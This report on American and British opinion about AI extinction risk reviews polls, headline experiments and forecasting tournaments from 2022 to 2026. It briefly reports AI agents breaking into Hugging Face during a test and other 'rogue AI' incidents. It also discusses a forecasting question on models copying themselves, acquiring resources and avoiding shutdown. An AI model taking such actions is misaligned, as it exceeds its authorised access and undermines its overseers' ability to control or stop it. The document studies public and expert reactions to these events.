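One explanation is that the fear is shallow. Many people may never think about the subject until a pollster raises it, and then choose the answer that sounds sensible. They can say that extinction is likely without giving anything up, but to put AI in their top two concerns they have to leave out something they care about.

Climate change offers a parallel. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post about YouGov's first extinction poll, pointed to a survey in which over half of young people thought humanity was doomed because of climate change, yet Europe's green parties had not seen a surge in support.

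Other answers suggest that people don't usually think of catastrophe when they think of AI. YouGov asked Britons about their first thoughts on AI in 2023, when the extinction statement was in the headlines. Of those asked, 17% said they thought of its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society.

But a low ranking doesn't prove that people's stated fears are insincere. Voters may rank issues by what they see governments acting on. When they choose the two most important issues, they are partly choosing what politicians should argue about, and they may leave out a danger that no party has offered to deal with. In April 2023, for example, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Even if few of them named nuclear weapons as a top election issue, the rest could still be afraid of nuclear war.

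Polling on what people want the government to do supports this reply. In Britain, the share who wanted the government to prepare realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. That share rose more than the share who put AI among the most likely causes of extinction. In April 2026, 48% of Americans wanted much more regulation of AI and another 27% wanted somewhat more. Otto adds that people who mention AI as an extinction risk often support far-reaching measures, such as a government-imposed pause.

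Wording doesn't seem to explain much of this support. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. When the question gave no arguments for either side, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. Support was 61% when the question quoted the fears in the pause letter, and 60% when it also quoted the letter's critics.

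But support for a policy can be as shallow as concern about a danger. The Argument found that voters would back a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. Demsas doubted that they had thought through what this would involve, since some might imagine payments of $15,000 a year and others $50,000. People can approve of a pause just as easily when nobody has mentioned its downsides.

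If voters' rankings depend on what governments do, AI should rank higher once parties start to argue over it, even if no more people think extinction is likely. If the concern is shallow, AI should stay near the bottom unless it begins to affect people's lives directly. The Argument's poll covers only six days, so it can't show whether AI had already started to move up.

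## Public opinion after the incidents and warnings of summer 2026

Americans probably became a little more afraid of AI ending humanity after the summer of 2026, mainly because liberals did. The much higher figures in some of the autumn's polls don't show that opinion changed, because those polls asked different questions from earlier ones.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to the White House accord

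In late July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The Los Angeles Times puts the number of agents at 700. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. According to SmarterArticles, members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The story reached a much wider audience after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger backed him the next day with his own estimate of more than 10%. The BBC, CBS, the Guardian and Axios covered the warnings, and on 12 September Vox ran an article headlined "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". The same day, Dario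 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that developers should control how fast AI capabilities improve. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed it.

President Trump disagreed, telling a reporter on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction and that his concern was failing to win at AI. He soon began calling the fears a hoax. On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, an agreement known as the White House accord.

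Most of the autumn's polls therefore took place during heavy news coverage of the subject. Like YouGov's British poll of May 2023, they may have measured concern near a peak.

### What the autumn polls found

The London firm Public First was the first to start polling, questioning Americans for the news outlet Politico the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. The remaining 15% or so presumably weren't sure. About half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while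 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that a larger share worried about people using the models to harm others. Harm can mean much less than extinction, so this poll measures a broader fear than Politico's.

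Later in the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When asked to choose which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. This is a little surprising after a summer of news about agents acting without permission. But without an earlier answer to the same question, it is unclear whether the incidents narrowed the gap.

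ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% of Americans in an October Ipsos poll saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%). Ipsos used a panel recruited by random selection, so this poll is less prone to self-selection bias than polls of volunteers.

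### Why the figures don't form a trend

An older poll shows why it would be misleading to read these results as a trend. In October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face disclosure, 53% of Americans told YouGov in a poll for Yahoo News that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

| Fieldwork | Pollster and sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 to 27 October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News, 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
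| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | YouGov, 1,099 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| 24 to 27 September 2026 | Quinnipiac, 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
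| 9 to 13 October 2026 | Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

The difference between the 27% that Jain reported in June and Politico's later 63% does not show that the warnings caused panic, nor does the difference between Yahoo's 53% and ABC's later 33% show that Americans had calmed down.

The two polls on how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, Yahoo's and The Argument's, differ by 26 points, and both came before the summer's incidents. Fear is unlikely to have halved between them, and YouGov's repeated question on concern shows no such fall. The gap more likely comes from differences in wording, answer options, surrounding questions or who was polled (all adults or registered voters).

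One person could also give very different answers without changing her mind. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction at 5%. In June she tells The Argument that extinction is unlikely. In September she tells Public First that the risk is moderate, because 5% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, and tells Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. She counts towards the 63% and the 73% in September but not the 27% in June.

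Quinnipiac's wording is also easier to agree with than YouGov's. YouGov asks about AI ending the human race, while Quinnipiac asks whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. Someone can accept that a threat may arise and still expect humanity to deal with it. So the 30-point gap between Quinnipiac's result and the 43% that YouGov (2025) reported for June 2025 doesn't measure a rise in fear.

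Headline figures also depend a lot on which answers the pollster counts. If Politico had counted only people who saw a significant risk or thought destruction almost certain, its headline figure would have been 37%, close to ABC's 33% a month later.

The Yahoo poll is another reason to be careful with a single large percentage. In it, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. But Android Central (2025) reports that 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% must have called both outcomes likely. Both can be true, since people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, but some respondents probably used "somewhat likely" to mean little more than that they could imagine the outcome.

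The blog SmarterArticles argues that the September warnings "did move the numbers", citing the Politico poll. That poll covers three days and comes with no earlier figure from the same question, so it can't show whether opinion changed. Belief may have risen, as the blog says, but the claim needs other evidence.

Chapman University's annual survey of American fears came out in October, but its interviews took place before the summer. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that fears about AI had entered the survey's top ten for the first time. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that the 1,221 adults were interviewed between 7 and 21 April, and that the survey had never before asked specifically about fears of AI. The two AI fears in the top ten were about harm to politics and the economy, not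 extinction.

### The few questions that pollsters repeated

YouGov provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison on extinction. In September 2026 it compared current concern about AI causing the end of humanity with its 2023 results. Concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals would be too large to be chance even if YouGov had questioned only 250 of them each time.

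These figures allow a rough national estimate. If liberals make up a quarter of adults, and people who are neither liberal nor conservative were as concerned as in 2023, the rise among liberals would add almost five points to total concern, and the fall among conservatives would subtract less than half a point. Total concern would then be about 50% starting from YouGov's April 2023 poll, or 47% starting from its November 2023 poll. Both estimates are above the 45% of April 2026.

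The comparison covers three years, so the rise in concern among liberals may not all have happened after the summer. But total concern was about the same in April 2026 as in April 2023. If liberals had already reached 61% by April 2026, concern among other people must have fallen. It seems more likely that at least part of the rise among liberals came after that month.

Two other YouGov reports from September also suggest rising concern, although they cover the risks and effects of AI in general. One, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), is based on a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September. In the other, YouGov described Britons as "increasingly worried" after the month's warnings.

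By contrast, when Quinnipiac repeated its question in September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite, which Quinnipiac called "little changed" from its March poll. Opinion had grown more negative before the summer. The March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), reported that a growing number of people saw more harm than good. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

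Both results could be accurate. Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone within ten years may become more afraid of extinction and still find a chatbot as useful or annoying as she did in March. The question about daily life would not measure the change in her fears. But if the September warnings had made people more hostile to AI in general, Quinnipiac's results should have shown some of that change.

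The Yahoo question seems not to have been repeated, though it would have been a good test because its result from before the summer was so clear. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania is well placed to provide such a test on other questions. Its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) describes two surveys with the same core questions about AI, one of 1,330 adults in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July. A third survey could show whether attitudes changed after September and whether they were already changing before then.

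### A gap between left and right

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, liberals were more concerned by 17 points. Conservatives' concern had not fallen much below its 2023 level, despite Trump's dismissal of the danger. His dismissal might have kept it from rising along with liberals' concern, but these figures can't show whether it did.

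Democrats were also more worried than Republicans in other polls, but the size of the gap varied. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But CBS News found that people's views didn't closely follow their party.

The Politico results may explain part of this disagreement. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of those who voted for Trump. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of each group thought this outcome almost certain. Harris voters were more likely to see a significant risk (26% against 17%) and about as likely to see a moderate one. The most alarmed people were therefore as common among Trump voters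 as among Harris voters, and a poll could find a large gap or none depending on which answers it counted.

Views on policy were also less divided than the debate in Washington might suggest. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause in AI development, as did 44% of Trump voters, who were more likely to want a pause than continued development. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a fuller version of the ABC article, adds that 54% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

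Neither party has gained much from this. In April, roughly equal shares of Americans trusted each party more on AI. In October, 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% the Republicans, but about half trusted neither party in both polls. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a similar result from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

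### Whether the concern lasted and reached the ballot box

The autumn polls are too close together to show whether the fear lasted. Ipsos finished its survey only four weeks after Public First, and the two firms asked different questions. American concern fell after the warnings of 2023, but most of that decline came more than seven months later. If opinion follows the same course this time, even a poll in December 2026 could miss most of the decline.

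Komsomolskaya Pravda reports that Russian Field and the website Naked Science surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online between 3 and 6 November. Of these, 59% thought fears of AI escaping human control were definitely or probably justified, and 31% thought they were exaggerated. Among those over 60, 68% called the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. The poll doesn't show how American opinion changed. In the United States, young people have been more afraid of extinction than older people, but the Russian question was only about losing control of AI.

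Politico's September survey covered 12,407 people in six countries, and the American result was not unusual. The site 72news.ru gives figures of 47.7% for the United States, 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France and 45.1% for Germany. It describes these as the shares of people who see risks in AI, but they are probably the shares who wanted a pause, because 48% of Americans supported one.

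It is also unclear whether AI rose among voters' priorities, because no pollster seems to have asked for the same kind of ranking since The Argument's June poll. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But respondents could rate any number of goals that highly, and about the same share did so for protecting workers.

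Support for particular measures was high, but it varied with the options offered. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When it offered several choices about the pace of AI, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Politico poll, which offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48% chose a pause. Many people seem to want AI progress to slow but not stop. CBS News interpreted its own results the same way.

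AI became an issue in the midterm campaign through data centres. In the ABC poll, 66% of Americans opposed building new ones in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community. Fear of extinction can't explain most of this opposition among Republicans. While 58% of them opposed a local data centre, only 24% saw a high risk of AI wiping out humanity, so at least 34% opposed a local data centre without seeing that risk as high. They may have been worried about electricity bills, noise or jobs. A candidate could therefore win votes by opposing data centres without persuading anyone that AI might cause extinction.

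## Which events moved which group

Nobody knows how much ChatGPT, the warnings of 2023 and later gains in AI capability each changed people's estimates of catastrophe risk. Experiments suggest that warnings make the public slightly more afraid, at least for a few minutes, and affect people new to the subject most. But in the spring of 2023, some of the most worried experts became less worried because others had begun to take the danger seriously.

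### How to tell whether an event changed someone's mind

The best way to test whether a warning changes people's judgments is to show it to a random half of a group and compare the two halves' answers. The halves should otherwise be alike, and any other news that week affects both. But researchers can use this method only for small things such as a headline, not for events like the release of GPT-4, and they usually measure the effect within minutes.

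The next best method is to survey the same people before and after an event, which removes the risk that a different sort of person answers the second time. Without a comparison group, though, something else that happened between the two surveys may explain the change, and people may guess which answer the organisers want.

Polls that question different people before and after an event are weaker evidence of a change in opinion, because the difference may come from a change in the sample. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, found this effect in 3.8 million Twitter posts about ChatGPT's launch by 1.6 million users. The posts became more critical over time, mainly because more sceptical people joined the discussion, while early users mostly kept their views.

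People's own explanations of why their views changed are the weakest evidence of cause, since people can be wrong about their reasons or prefer ones that sound good. But when several events happen within weeks of each other, they can at least say which of them they had in mind, which a poll of strangers can't show.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings of 2023

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings of 2023 all came between two AI Impacts surveys, so their separate effects on published researchers are unknown. Over that period, researchers brought forward their date for high-level machine intelligence by 13 years, while their median estimate of extinction risk stayed at 5%. This could mean that the products impressed researchers more than the warnings did. Alternatively, the products may have made some researchers more worried while the new political interest in AI safety reassured others, leaving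 the median unchanged.

The best-known British polling figures have the same problem. The share of Britons who put AI among the likeliest causes of extinction rose by ten percentage points between February 2022 and May 2023, and YouGov mentions both ChatGPT and the extinction statement as background. It also quotes the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who responded to the statement by assuring people that the government was looking into the danger, so some people may have first heard about the statement from a politician.

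In Otto's figures from the Existential Risk Observatory's American surveys, unprompted awareness of AI as an extinction risk rose by five points between December 2022 and April 2023, a period that included the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter. It rose by only three points over the following year, which included Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement.

With 300 people in each survey, the first rise is about two standard errors and the second about one. The extinction statement therefore had no clear effect on this measure by the following spring. It may have caused a temporary jump that went undetected, because the Observatory ran no survey in the summer of 2023.

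Two YouGov polls of Americans in April 2023 come closest to an experiment on the pause letter's effect. Only the first told respondents about the letter before asking about extinction, but concern was the same in both. Mentioning the letter doesn't seem to have increased stated concern, though many respondents had probably already heard of it.

The follow-up also randomly varied the wording of the pause question. Support for a pause was only a few points higher when the question quoted the fears in the letter, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

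Polls on the extinction statement measured whether people agreed with it, not whether it changed their minds. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In July 2023, 70% of voters agreed with the same sentence in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. Neither poll has a baseline from before the statement, so some respondents may already have held this view.

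Rethink Priorities also asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 8.8% said that AI would remain under human control, and 5% said that it couldn't cause harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous. Doubts about AI's abilities were therefore probably not the main reason people dismissed the danger, so better models might persuade fewer sceptics than one would expect.

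Attitudes to AI in Switzerland became more negative after ChatGPT's release. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples of 1,514 people before the launch and 1,488 after it, though their questions weren't about catastrophe. The second group was less willing to accept the use of AI in important decisions and wanted more human oversight. Baumann and colleagues link the change to the boom in generative AI, but the survey can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of reading about it.

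### What warnings do in experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested news headlines on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. Of the participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

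The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. An average rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up one point and the rest staying put. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, a smaller part of the scale, and that rise was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

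It isn't clear which belief changed. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone can believe AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after their first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. For existential risks, they describe only the effect on perceived capability as consistent.

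The warnings did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. People seem able to add a fear of extinction to their other worries about AI without giving any up. This may be why polls can find widespread concern about extinction among people who mention jobs when asked for their first thoughts on AI.

Arguments had a smaller and less consistent effect in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a report on a survey its organisers call "small and scrappy". About 570 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, then each read one argument and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average started at 24% and rose by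 about 1.3%, apparently meaning percentage points.

Much of this movement was probably noise. As a control, the organisers presented the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production as a reason to fear AI. It ranked above two of the ten real arguments at raising estimates, and people rated it the third most compelling of the 11. People also changed their answers more often when they used a slider, presumably because they couldn't return it to exactly the same spot.

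The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. The argument was that experts gave human extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%. One reader suggested that people who had started with a higher number moved down towards the experts' figure. If that is right, publicising the median from the AI Impacts survey could reassure much of the public. The extinction statement contained no probability, so it couldn't have lowered anyone's estimate in this way.

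Counterarguments mattered even more. In the first, much smaller poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Afterward, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. News reports about warnings often quote a critic, so they may raise fear less than the same warnings do in a one-sided experiment.

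The Existential Risk Observatory has tested real media items. *Paper summary* describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis of how well such items communicate the risk to Americans and Dutch people. In a follow-up, *AI X-risk in the news*, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 before and after seeing an article or a video, and said how they would vote on an AI moratorium.

These tests are closer to ordinary news reading than rewritten headlines are. But someone who has just watched a video about extinction can easily guess what the organisers hope to find, and the Observatory exists to raise awareness of the danger. A reader of the first study also warned that people who use Prolific, the site that supplied participants, are unusually liberal and educated. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific, but they balanced their samples by ideology and gender.

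A much longer warning had a larger effect on an audience at Harvard. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes summarising the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after.

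*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean estimate among 89 people of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The change depended heavily on how much they already knew about the subject.

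| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates beforehand, so newcomers didn't move further just because they had started lower. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. Perhaps the experts had also heard Soares's case before and learned little from it this time. But the fall among experts comes from only two people, who had described themselves as experts.

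The study has no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of its two authors. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and may have felt some pressure to agree with it. The paper came out in the same month as the event, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

A film may reach far more people than a lecture or an open letter. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary about climate change, made the public care more about their subjects and led people to act. If films and television do the same for AI, looking only for the effects of famous letters will miss part of what shapes public fear.

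### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger. Eleven were experts concerned about AI, whom the organisers found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The other 11, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament.

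Participants debated online and in one-to-one video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In such a collapse, fewer than a million people would be alive or the world economy would be smaller than $1 trillion a year.

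By the end of the project, the sceptics' median had gone from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. In the concerned group, six participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them. This small convergence was partly due to an outside event, the reaction to GPT-4, which coincided with the project and which several participants gave among their reasons.

| Group | Change in estimate | Outside events mentioned |
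|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% to 30% | Greater public awareness, which made a slowdown more likely |
| Concerned | 25% to 20% | Relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| Concerned | 21% to 18% | The EU and the US seemed likely to regulate AI |
| Sceptical | 3% to 2% | Regulation seemed likely to restrict open-source work and slow AI down |
| Sceptical | 0.1% to 0.2% | Hinton and others who had helped develop AI thought it dangerous |

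The participant who went from 60% to 30% cited the extinction statement as one reason, although it was meant to draw attention to the danger. People who have never heard of the danger learn from such a statement that it may exist, but an expert who already believes in it has reason to worry less after learning that company heads and governments may do something about it.

If some published researchers reacted one way and some the other, the 2023 warnings could have changed many estimates without changing the median. This is only a possibility, because it rests on the explanations of a few people who were far more involved in the debate than most researchers. The sceptic in the last row also raised the estimate for other reasons, including a closer reading of the question.

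Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would change participants' minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, or a similar evaluator, that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If it happened, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 0.25% and the concerned group's from 22.9% to 30.5%, which would widen the gap between them in percentage points.

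If there were no such finding by 2030, the concerned group would be less worried. Across both possible outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues expected that learning the answer would shrink the typical gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. One concerned participant's estimate would even fall from 60% to 3% after a positive finding. The participant reasoned that a hostile system would gain little by openly demonstrating such abilities, so one that did was probably safe.

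The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. Most ordinary progress in AI would not change their views. The median sceptic's view, for example, would be the same whether or not AI could write 10,000 lines of code without bugs by 2030, or solve new mathematical problems.

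This indifference makes more sense given that both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

This reflected different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for advanced AI. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans reached most continents. The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

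### Whether experts follow capability and the public follows the news

Experts may have responded to what AI can do, and the public to headlines and warnings. The best evidence for this comes from between autumn 2023 and December 2024, when developers kept releasing better models. American concern about extinction fell by seven points over that period, while researchers' mean estimate rose by about two. If the public had been responding to AI's capabilities, its concern should have risen too. Individual experts such as Christiano have also cited AI's progress as a reason for alarm.

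The first year after ChatGPT fits poorly with the claim that more capable AI raises experts' estimates of catastrophe risk, because researchers shortened their timelines without raising those estimates. They might think AI more dangerous if they came to doubt that anyone could control it, but a better chatbot is not necessarily evidence that AI can't be controlled. Experts may adjust their timelines in response to new capabilities but need other evidence to change their estimates of the danger.

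Experts also respond to other people's opinions. For the sceptics in the forecasting project, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk. For the concerned group, the second most informative was whether alignment researchers would change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would treat a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. This would make it hard to tell whether AI capabilities or other people's opinions had moved an expert, since new capabilities may have persuaded a colleague whose opinion then influenced the expert.

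Warnings don't fully explain public fear either. American concern rose by six points between March and June 2025, and no warning as prominent as the extinction statement seems to account for the rise. Direct experience may also matter, since frequent users of AI tools were more concerned in 2023 than people who never used them.

The incidents of summer 2026 are the hardest case because they were both demonstrations of capability and news stories. After them, the Observatory's measure of unprompted awareness rose to 34%, from 24% in the previous survey. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* offers the personal impression that faster progress in AI, the summer's "rogue AI" incidents and the media attention may all have contributed. If each survey again had 300 participants, the rise is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real, but its cause is uncertain.

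There is no comparable figure for published researchers, whom AI Impacts last surveyed in December 2024. No experiment seems to have compared how researchers and the public react to the same evidence, but Hoes and Gilardi's design could be adapted to do so. A random third of each group could see results from a dangerous-capability test, another third a warning signed by experts, and the rest nothing. Everyone would then estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause catastrophe.

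In 2023, the sceptics among the Forecasting Research Institute's 22 participants said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views more than arguments would. AI agents have since broken into a company during a test. The institute could question the participants again to find out whether this was the kind of demonstration the sceptics meant.

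## Whether the gap closed when both groups were asked the same question

No survey seems to have asked experts and the public the same question about AI catastrophe at two dates, so none has shown whether their views have moved closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest by asking experts and superforecasters about the same kind of AI disaster in 2022 and 2026. The superforecasters' median answer hardly changed, while the experts' fell by more than half, probably because the institute asked a different kind of expert the second time.

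### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In a summary written with the institute, Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while a companion summary by Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants first made their own forecasts and were encouraged to write down their reasons. They then joined teams, discussed the questions and wrote a joint document with the strongest argument for the team's median forecast and plausible reasons for going higher or lower. The institute offered incentives for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

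In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director explained that the tournament asked about human extinction and about catastrophe, which the institute defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Today that would be more than 800 million people.

The table gives median estimates for 2100. The AI rows cover only the AI experts, and the other rows cover all the experts.

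| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | College graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | – |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | – |

At one point in the interview, Karger gives 6% and 1% as the estimates for extinction caused by AI, but those were the medians for extinction from any cause.

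AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

The last column comes from a separate survey of 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2%, a little below the AI experts' median and about five times the superforecasters'. Whether the public was more or less worried than the experts therefore depends on whether superforecasters count as experts.

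Graduates don't represent the whole public, and their answers were unstable. When the institute gave them examples of low-probability events in a follow-up, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. Karger doesn't think anyone knows how to get reliable estimates of such small probabilities, so the experts' figures may also be too high or too low.

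The graduates' other answers were hard to reconcile. Their median estimate for the year humanity would die out was 2500, earlier than the experts' 6261 or the superforecasters' 15,000. They also expected only 9 billion more people to be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take about 69 years, until early in the 2090s. Many graduates had probably not worked out what their answers implied.

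### The 2026 panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that answers regular surveys about AI. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the experts' median answers under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Insider.gr, which relays Bloomberg's account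 of the survey, gives the median answers without either assumption.

| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
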